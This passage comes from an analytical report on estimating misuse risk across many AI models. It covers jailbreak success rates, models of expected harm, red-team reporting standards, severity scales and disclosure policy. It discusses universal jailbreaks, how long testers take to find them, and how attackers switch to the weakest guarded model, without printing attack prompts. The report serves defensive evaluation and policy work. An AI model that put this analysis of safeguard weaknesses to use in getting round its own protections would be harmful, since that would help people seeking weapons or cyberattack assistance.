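| Hosted models and E, without C | 96% | 14% | 55% |

Removing C makes almost no difference to the risk for the easier tasks but cuts it by two-thirds for the harder ones. Using the average would give a reduction of about a fifth, so the two groups of tasks need separate estimates.

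### From access to expected harm

Converting the ecosystem success probability, or chance of access, to harm takes two more inputs:

extra events per year = adversaries per year × chance of access × added chance of harm given access

Suppose 50 adversaries a year attempt one of the harder tasks and concentrate on C, which gives them a 57 percent chance of access. Each has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a serious event without help from the models and a 0.5 percent chance with it, so access adds 0.4 percentage points. The calculation is:

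50 × 0.57 × 0.004 = 0.11 extra events per year

That is about one extra event every nine years. Without help from the models, the same 50 people would cause 0.05 events a year.

The 0.1 percent baseline has to include everything else the adversary could use. If E can't complete the task but still helps enough to raise the chance of harm to 0.3 percent, the hosted models add only 0.2 percentage points, and the result halves to 0.057.

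Developers use different baselines. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which compares the help a model gives novices in biology with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. A 2021 baseline measures how much AI has added in total, but not how much one more release adds in 2026.

*Beam Model Technical Report* describes a small trial of whether Beam gave novices more help than a current model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The result was not statistically significant, and one participant was a large outlier. Beam's developers concluded that neither model gives novices material help. A trial that small is weak evidence for that conclusion, but a current model is the right baseline for a decision about a single release.

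### Which inputs matter most

The table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values. The ranges are invented.

| Input | Low value | High value | Extra events per year | Ratio of high to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversaries per year | 5 | 500 | 0.011 to 1.1 | 100 |
| Chance of access | 14% | 100% | 0.028 to 0.20 | 7 |
| Added chance of harm | 0.04 points | 4 points | 0.011 to 1.1 | 100 |

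Because the inputs are multiplied, their uncertainties add on a logarithmic scale. If the three inputs vary independently and their ranges are equally cautious, the chance of access accounts for about 8 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the result, and the other two account for about 46 percent each. Even perfect red-team data would therefore leave most of the uncertainty about harm unresolved.

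This conclusion depends on the ranges, but hundredfold ranges are realistic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives a central estimate that 0.3 per million people with a doctorate in laboratory biology would try to make a dangerous virus in a given year, with a range from 0.03 to 3. In a survey of 11 reviewers, the typical range covered about a factor of ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the annual chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

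The added chance of harm is also hard to infer from experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters about a hypothetical trial in which AI made people five times as successful at laboratory work. Given that result, they judged a human-caused outbreak only twice as likely. If access doubled the chance of harm in the worked example instead of multiplying it by five, the estimate would fall from 0.11 to 0.03 extra events a year. The comparison is rough, because the forecast covers all human-caused outbreaks, including those caused by people who don't use AI.

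Evidence from cyber risk is less clear. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) found in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage contributed similarly to the uncertainty. But they assumed every attacker had full access to the AI, so their result can't show how much uncertainty access would add.

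Access contributes little in the worked example because the chance of access, 57 percent, is close to the maximum of 100. If every model were well guarded and the chance of access could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent, access would matter as much as the other two inputs.

A defender can still compare safeguards without knowing the other inputs. Removing C lowers the chance of access from 57 to 28 percent, which roughly halves the expected harm whether there are five adversaries or 500. This holds only if removing C doesn't change the number of adversaries. Righetti points out that people may be more likely to attempt an attack if they expect to succeed, in which case removing C could cut the harm by more than half.

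Righetti's model shows how large that effect could be. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when the laboratory success rate of science graduates rose to about 10 percent, and below 33,000 when the share of graduates willing to try rose to one per million. When both rose, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year.

### How published methods take this step

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct method for converting red-team results into an estimate of harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked people to forecast the annual risk under different conditions. The table compares these with the other quantitative methods.

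| Method | Where the inputs come from | How it treats safeguards | Does it cover several models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Expert surveys, capability tests and red-team times | They delay the adversary | No |
| Murray and colleagues | Nine experts for one scenario, simulated experts for all nine | Attackers get past them | Not separately |
| Righetti | Case studies, comparable events, interviews and a survey | None in place | No |
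| Anterola and colleagues | Mostly the researchers' own assumptions | A multiplier for how the developer releases the model | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters | Measures across the industry | Only as a group |

#### Safeguards as a delay

In the worked example, an adversary either gets access or doesn't. Clymer and colleagues instead treat safeguards as adding to the time an adversary must spend. Their adversary is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

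Red-teamers work through a set of harmful requests, and the developer records the time they need to get past the safeguards for r requests, E(r). A separate team measures how long it takes to get around account bans, and the developer adds that time. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year, the damage from each success and how long novices are willing to spend. They also estimate the chance of success after a given time without the assistant. They use capability tests to estimate that chance with an unguarded assistant and Q, the number of requests a novice makes per day. The risk is then:

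risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success over the time novices will spend

A novice who makes r requests spends r/Q days on the project and another E(r) days on getting past the safeguards. The guarded assistant therefore gives the same chance of success as the unguarded one, only later:

chance with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days = chance without safeguards after r/Q days

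Suppose a novice who makes five requests a day to an unguarded assistant has a 2 percent chance of success after 30 days. If getting past the safeguards for those 150 requests adds 60 days, the novice reaches the same 2 percent chance on day 90. The more novices give up before then, the more the safeguards reduce risk. The assistant's uplift is the risk with the assistant minus the risk without it.

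The method covers one assistant, and other AI models appear only as tools that the red team may use. But a novice can choose the capable model whose safeguards take the least time to get past. If a second model's safeguards take two days to get past instead of 60, the novice reaches 2 percent on day 32, and the first model's safeguards make no difference. To apply the method to an ecosystem, an analyst should use the shortest E(r) among the capable models the novice can access.

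The same problem affects the plan for responding to new jailbreaks. In a simulation with example inputs, Clymer and colleagues found that risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared. A developer who restricted access within one month would therefore act in time, but novices could still switch to another vulnerable model. Clymer and colleagues call their simulation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

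#### Expert estimates of cyber risk

Murray and colleagues estimate how much AI raises annual losses in nine kinds of cyberattack. For one kind, ransomware against small businesses, they invited 43 security experts to take part, and nine agreed. Each expert saw the hardest benchmark task that a hypothetical AI could solve. For each input to the estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They discussed their answers and estimated again.

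To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers also had a language model play five security experts. For the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the model's. In two of the nine scenarios, losses appeared to fall with the AI of late 2025, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

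Their method could cover several models without much change. It already combines alternative techniques for completing one step of an attack. The researchers calculate the probability that at least one technique succeeds if the attacker can try them all, and use a separate rule if the attacker has time for only one. An analyst could apply the same two rules to models, depending on whether the attacker can try them all or has to choose one.

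#### A multiplier for how a model is released

Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attacks, the chance of success, the harm per success, and a factor for how the developer releases the model. This factor is 1 for public API access, less than 1 for restricted access, and can exceed 1 for open weights.

Anterola and colleagues' central estimate is that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in cybercrime losses. Keeping the increase below $1 billion would require cutting exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public level. They describe both numbers as illustrative. The dollar figures scale with an estimate of total cybercrime that could range from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and exclude any benefit from defenders using AI. For biological risk, they judged the evidence too thin to give a number.

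The multiplier describes one model's release and doesn't account for other available models. If an equally capable model stayed open to the public, attackers could switch to it, and restricting the first model to 1.5 percent would prevent much less harm than the calculation implies.

#### Forecasts of biological risk

Righetti estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent if AI could coach people through both laboratory work and planning. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures assume no safeguards, so anyone who wants access has a 100 percent chance of getting it. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters gave similar estimates, with a median rise in expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. They had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered, so their agreement is weaker evidence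 than independent estimates would be.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey comes closest to an ecosystem estimate. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Even with that AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent if frontier models had to be closed-weight and protected against jailbreaks, and if companies that make DNA had to screen customers and orders.

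Those conditions cover all frontier models, so the forecast avoids the problem of adversaries switching to an unguarded one. But the 0.4 percent figure also includes the effect of DNA screening and doesn't separate out how much of the reduction comes from AI safeguards. It also doesn't indicate how much of the benefit would remain if one developer failed to comply, which a combined estimate from red-team results can help determine.

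## What evaluators should publish

Red-team reports rarely contain enough detail for an outsider to combine results across models. Different testers publish different quantities, and the most common formats leave out how much the models' failures overlap.

### Current conventions

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives rates by number of attempts, which an analyst can use to calculate bounds. But these rates cover one model without its production safeguards, and the analyst can't match the results request by request with another developer's.

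The time the UK AI Security Institute's experts take to find a jailbreak is more useful for estimating what a skilled team could do. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. But one search is weak evidence of the average time. If the chance of success per hour is constant, a single success after six hours is consistent with an average from about 1.6 to 240 hours. The institute could narrow that range by publishing how long every search took, including the failed ones, and how many people worked on it.

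CNAS also reports that by January 2026, testers had spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak. By the 3/n rule, finding one would take an average of at least 570 hours for those testers and the attacks they knew. The next month, the UK institute developed a stronger automated attack. The institute later took only hours to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 in single-turn conversations, and days to extend the jailbreak to longer tasks. The defences may have differed, but an analyst who applied the 570-hour figure to later attackers could have greatly overestimated the time they needed. Evaluators should therefore publish the date and a list of attack methods alongside the hours spent.

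FAR.AI's dollar figures convert easily into a chance of success within a budget, but they leave out adaptive attacks and the overlap between models. Timm and colleagues could probably report this overlap from data they already have. In their first stage, they ran 1,500 attacks on the same 40 requests against all four models, producing about 240,000 results. The later stages are less suitable because they dropped an attack for a model on which it did badly but continued it on others.

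FAR.AI also publishes a pass-or-fail test, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model passes if no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets usable help from it with weapons or cyberattacks. An analyst can infer from a failure that an attacker can break the model with little effort, but can't infer a low success probability from a pass because, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge, a pass rules out only the listed attacks.

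The industry consortium MLCommons reports a "resilience gap", which *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) defines as the share of safe responses to ordinary harmful prompts minus the share when testers add jailbreaks. Suppose one model falls from 98 to 78 percent safe and another from 50 to 45. The second has the smaller gap, 5 points instead of 20, but under attack it gives unsafe answers 55 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the first. The gap helps a company see how much attacks weaken its own product, but an analyst estimating ecosystem risk needs the rate of unsafe answers under attack.

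That draft benchmark also covers only open-weight models and doesn't name them, which is MLCommons' policy for unfinished benchmarks. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) had already complained in *HELM Safety* that the UK institute published results for five models without identifying them. Nobody can add an anonymous model to a list of the models a particular adversary can reach.

Gray Swan's tracker is probably the best regular public source for calculating bounds, because it names the models and separates chemistry from biology, but it doesn't report the overlap. The combined index from Artificial Analysis can't be used to calculate even the bounds.

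### Ratings for individual jailbreaks

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks in November 2026. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the scale grades how much capability a jailbreak adds, its scope, and how easily people can deploy it. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank software flaws.

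A draft that Anthropic published in the summer covers similar ground for cyber jailbreaks and explains the scoring. It has four axes:

| Axis | What scores high | What scores low |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts | Nothing beyond the attacker's existing tools |
| Breadth | Works on many kinds of target or task | Works on a single vulnerability |
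| Ease of weaponization | The model does most of the work | The user needs time and skill with language models |
| Discoverability | Already public, or nearly so | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the overall level is zero.

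A severity rating describes one known jailbreak. The ecosystem success probability depends on how likely an adversary is to have at least one jailbreak that works on a reachable model, which can't be calculated from a list of ratings. Suppose five models each have one highly rated jailbreak, and an adversary has a 10 percent chance of getting any given jailbreak. If the same jailbreak works on all five models, the adversary has a 10 percent chance of success. If each model requires a different jailbreak and the chances are independent, the adversary has a 41 percent chance, even though the ratings could be the same in both cases.

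Ratings also depend on who has been looking. A model with no rated jailbreaks may be secure, or it may have attracted few testers.

Anthropic's scale does account for the wider ecosystem in one way, by measuring capability gain against the tools attackers already have. Its example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw that month, so the rating would be severe. The same behaviour would be rated zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

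This is a sensible way to judge one jailbreak, but it can fail in the same way as marginal contributions. If two models have the same new ability and attackers can jailbreak both, raters might give each jailbreak a zero because they count the other jailbroken model as an existing tool.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a scoring system that counts how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects, which it calls the "blast radius". This count is useful for a jailbreak that many people might copy, but it matters less when one person needs only a single answer.

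Software security measures severity and probability separately. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* examines CVSS and two later systems for lessons. One of the later systems, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within 30 days. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would be closer than a severity score to what an ecosystem estimate requires, though analysts would still have to combine forecasts across jailbreaks and models.

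Severity ratings still help evaluators decide where a jailbreak belongs in an estimate. Capability gain and breadth indicate which goals the jailbreak serves, while discoverability and ease of weaponization help estimate how much effort an adversary would need to copy and use it.

### A record for every test

A report should give these details for each model:

| Item | What to publish | Why it matters |
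|---|---|---|
| Model version and date | Exact version, active safeguards, test dates | Providers change models after release |
| Access route | Website, programming interface or download, and type of account | Determines who can reach the model |
| Request set | Number of requests by domain and difficulty | Lets analysts match the adversary's goal |
| Attack set | Types of attack, and which model each was developed on | Attacks built for one model make it look weaker than the rest |
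| Attempts per request | Maximum number, stopping rule, and whether attacks adapted | Needed for repeated attempts |
| Success rule | What a response had to contain | Separates useful help from a mere non-refusal |
| Judge error | True and false positive rates for each model, and number of labels | Needed to correct the rates |
| Counts | Successes and attempts, as well as percentages | 0 of 30 and 0 of 3,000 are both 0 percent |
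| Effort | Money, hours, people and lost accounts, including failed searches | Needed to match a budget |
| Capability after the jailbreak | Task scores under the same jailbreak | A broken model may still be unable to help |
| Attacks held back | Number, and whether they would raise the rate | The published rate may be too low |
| Models not tested | Names and reasons | The published results set no limit on them |

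If testers leave a dangerous jailbreak out of the results until the developer has fixed it, they might publish an attack success rate of 2 percent for a model that the withheld attack breaks 60 percent of the time. They can keep the jailbreak's details private and still warn readers that the published rate is a minimum.

Most of these details take little extra work to publish. Maple and colleagues make this point about testing several attack configurations, since anyone who reports the best one must already have the results for the others. Measuring judge error takes more work because people have to label responses, and measuring capability does too because testers have to run a second set of tasks.

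Goel and colleagues list records that a company should keep for auditors. They include the random seeds, the judge's configuration, and a log of every prompt and response with its time, model version and attack settings. The log also includes hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. If the file changes, so does its hash. A tester could publish the hashes immediately and show the file to an auditor later, and the auditor could check that it was the same file. The tester would need to add a secret random string to short prompts before hashing them, because an outsider could otherwise guess a prompt and confirm the guess by computing its hash.

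### Sharing the overlap

The record above doesn't show how the models' failures overlap, so evaluators should also publish an outcome matrix. It should identify each request and attack by a code number and list the number of successes and attempts for each model. The matrix can omit the text of prompts and responses, but it would still show which models are weak and how widely each attack works.

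If even that is too sensitive, testers can publish how many models answered each request. Suppose they put 200 requests to four models:

| Models that answered | None | One | Two | Three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | 150 | 30 | 12 | 6 | 2 |

Of the 200 requests, 50 were answered by at least one model, so the combined rate is 25 percent. The average model answered 10 percent, and four independent models at that rate would have had a combined rate of 34 percent. These counts give the combined rate without identifying a model, a request or an attack, but nobody can use them to calculate the rate with a fifth model included or to work out which model to repair.

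Testers could instead publish each model's rate and the covariance for each pair. Analysts can then calculate the share of requests that both models in a pair answered, which is p_A × p_B + Cov. Let S₁ be the sum of the n models' rates and S₂ the sum of those shares over all pairs. Then:

S₁ − S₂ ≤ P(at least one model answers) ≤ S₁ − (2/n) × S₂

If k models answer a request, that request adds k to the first sum and k(k − 1)/2, the number of pairs among those models, to the second. For any k from 1 to n, k − k(k − 1)/2 is at most 1 and k − k(k − 1)/n is at least 1, which proves both bounds.

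In the example, S₁ is 40 percent and S₂ is 21 percent, so the combined rate lies between 19 and 29.5 percent. If one model's own rate is above 19 percent, that rate is the better lower bound. The rates alone would give an upper bound of 40 percent. The covariances narrow the range considerably without revealing individual requests or attacks.

### A table for the whole ecosystem

A group with results for several models should also publish a combined table. Each row should cover one domain, one level of task difficulty and one kind of adversary. The first row below assigns the figures from the worked example to biology. The second contains only what an outsider can fill in from Gray Swan's rates for two recent models.

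| Domain | Task level | Budget | Estimate | Bounds | Models covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (invented) | Too hard for open-weight models | 20 attempts at each model | 41% | 38–52% | Four hosted models | Adaptive attacks |
| Chemistry (real) | Unknown | One attempt at each model | None | 5.7–7.1% | GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | All other models |

The bounds use only the per-model rates, so readers can check them without seeing the matrix. The publisher should give the range for sampling error separately, since more trials would shrink that range but wouldn't narrow bounds that come from unknown overlap.

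The invented case also needs a row for an adversary who makes all 80 attempts on the weakest model.

### Whether publication helps attackers

Naming the weakest model shows attackers which one to target, which in the worked example raises an attacker's chance of success from 41 to 57 percent. But the developer may also respond to the publicity by bringing that model up to the standard of the next weakest, which would lower the chance to 28 percent.

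With those numbers, publication lowers the average chance over a year if the repair takes less than about five and a half months. This assumes that, without publication, adversaries would have spread their attempts evenly and the developer would have done nothing. If adversaries already know which model is weak, for instance because people trade jailbreaks for it, publication harms defenders much less.

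Telling the developer first avoids most of the trade-off. Timm and colleagues published shortened examples of harmful answers and sent the full versions privately to the companies concerned. Testers could go further and release results in stages:

- The developer gets the prompts and responses immediately.
- The public gets the combined estimate at once, without model names if a serious weakness is still open.
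- The names and per-model rates follow after a repair or a fixed deadline, whichever comes first.
- Approved researchers and government institutes get the coded matrix, and only they and the developer see the sensitive parts.

Without a deadline, a developer could prevent publication by never fixing the problem. Waiting for a repair makes little sense for open-weight models, since people can keep the vulnerable version. Delaying publication for these models can only give other defenders time to prepare, such as the owners of computer systems that the models could help attack.

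### Training against the test

A developer that knows the test requests can train its model to refuse them without making it much safer. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. MLCommons's ordinary safety benchmark has a public practice set and a hidden official set. Goel and colleagues took the prompts for their draft jailbreak benchmark from the practice set, so a good score on the draft is weaker evidence of safety than a good score on hidden prompts would be.

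Sharing results is safer than sharing requests. Testers can also keep two matched sets of requests, publish one, and compare a model's scores on both. If a model complies with 1 percent of the public requests and 10 percent of the private ones, its developer has probably trained on the public set, and the analyst should use the 10 percent figure.

Errors in private tests are harder for outsiders to spot. The test of 17 jailbreak methods discussed earlier contained requests that weren't clearly harmful, and Chouldechova and colleagues could show this only because they could read the requests. Independent reviewers should therefore see at least a random sample of any private test set.

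Training against known attacks can also be legitimate. Timm and colleagues want developers to use tests like theirs to generate data for better safeguards, and a model that learns to resist common jailbreaks is harder for ordinary attackers to break. But its new score isn't evidence about attacks that nobody has tried.

### What developers stand to lose

Evaluators should publish the hours they spent testing alongside the number of jailbreaks they found. Otherwise, the developer that tests most thoroughly may look the worst. If two equally weak models each yield one jailbreak for every ten hours of testing, a company that spends 100 hours would expect to report ten jailbreaks, while one that spends ten hours would expect to report one.

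Legal risk is harder to deal with. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that documenting a danger may later help plaintiffs prove that the developer was negligent. A company may therefore prefer not to acknowledge a report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI, now called SpaceXAI, a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

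Developers also dispute what published results mean. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told WIRED that FAR.AI's findings were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. That is a fair reason to publish severity and capability alongside the counts. The count is still informative, since an attack that worked on most weapons requests in a domain is a serious failure under almost any rating. Anthropic, whose model had done well in the same test, told WIRED that the findings reflected its investment in safeguards.

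If publication is voluntary, companies with good results have more reason to publish. An independent group that tests every important model under the same rules would reduce this bias. It should also name the models it couldn't test, so that readers don't mistake a refusal to cooperate for a clean result.

### Reporting jailbreaks that outsiders find

Outside researchers often discover jailbreaks before formal tests include them. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete way to report them. Both companies require participants in their programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks to sign non-disclosure agreements. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

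These agreements especially obscure which vulnerabilities models share. If a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models and reports it to only one, it is unclear whether the agreement allows the researcher to tell the others. The first company may fix its model while the attack still works on the rest.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers for four changes that they could make immediately:

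- Agreements should protect full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They should also allow reports to governments and other affected developers.
- Developers should publish their rules for grading severity. An independent expert should hear appeals, and if a company overrules the expert, its published statistics should include that decision.
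- Reporting should be possible all year and cover both weapons and cyber risks.
- Companies should routinely share jailbreak data and defences with each other.

The last proposal could build partly on an existing arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the weaknesses that Forum members can share information about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the arrangement. Sharing can help members fix their models, but it doesn't let outsiders check an ecosystem estimate.

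In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would take in reports, grade them by one set of rules, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period of secrecy, it would help researchers publish and release statistics on the frequency, severity and repair time of jailbreaks for each model. The proposal is based on CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process.

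Repair times would be particularly useful because they show how long a copied jailbreak is likely to keep working. Report frequencies would be harder to use, since a popular model may get more reports because more people attack it. The clearinghouse would therefore also need some measure of how many people attacked each model and for how long.

Google has argued against special reporting programmes on the grounds that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so both sides have an interest in the outcome. But the case for telling every affected company about a jailbreak doesn't depend on how quickly any one of them can fix it.

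### What governments have asked for

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon and other companies reportedly jailbroke Claude Fable 5 within days of its release and got information useful for cyberattacks. CNAS reports that Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. The US Commerce Department then used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the model, including those inside the United States. It was the first time the government had restricted an AI model this way. Anthropic then withdrew the model from everyone.

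Anthropic called the jailbreak potentially narrow and said the evidence was only verbal, while the administration said a highly credible partner had reported it. A basic test record would have helped settle their disagreement about how serious it was, even if only officials and the company could see it. The number of requests tried, the share answered and the results on other models would have shown whether the jailbreak was narrow and whether Fable 5 was unusual.

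#### The effect of restricting one model

Withdrawing one model lowers the ecosystem success probability by at most that model's marginal contribution. Suppose only two models, X and Y, can do an advanced cyber task, and an adversary has a 5 percent chance of breaking X and a 3 percent chance of breaking Y. The chance of breaking at least one is between 5 and 8 percent, depending on how likely the adversary is to break both. If a government takes X offline, the chance falls to 3 percent, a drop of 2 to 5 percentage points. For an easier task that an unguarded open-weight model can also do, withdrawing X lowers the chance by almost nothing.

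The benefit also lasts only until the restriction ends or another model catches up. Fable 5 was available again within about a month. In the meantime, the order affected legitimate users as well, including people who used the model to defend their own systems.

If a repair to X worked completely, requiring it would reduce the risk on the advanced task as much as withdrawing X would, and X would stay available. A requirement that covers both X and Y could reduce the risk much more. Even a modest standard for both models would prevent an adversary from simply switching to the one the order didn't mention.

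An order against one company can also affect others indirectly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that government pressure explains why Anthropic now has a much more open reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks than for weapons-related ones. Researchers can join the cyber programme without a non-disclosure agreement and can report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on its severity scale after the episode. These changes may do more to reduce misuse risk across the ecosystem than Fable 5 being unavailable for a few weeks did. But an order that follows a reported jailbreak could also make other developers less willing to receive reports about their own models.

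#### Testing across models

CNAS recommends a permanent process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency. Officials would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations of it, and test it on models across the ecosystem. They would then judge how many kinds of request it works on, whether it works in long conversations and autonomous tasks, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people can obtain it.

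Testing a reported attack on other models is the most valuable step for an ecosystem estimate. It would show whether repairing one model is enough, and one report could lead to repairs in several models. To estimate an overall success rate, officials would also need regular testing that includes failed attacks.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that by early August the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced US models. To estimate misuse risk, the government would have to pair the results of these tests with red-team results for the same models.

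Industry may write its own reporting rules first. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch a standards body without government oversight by early 2027. A reporting format shared by three of the largest developers would make their models much easier to compare. It would improve the combined risk estimate less if developers that have weaker safeguards or release open-weight models did not use it.
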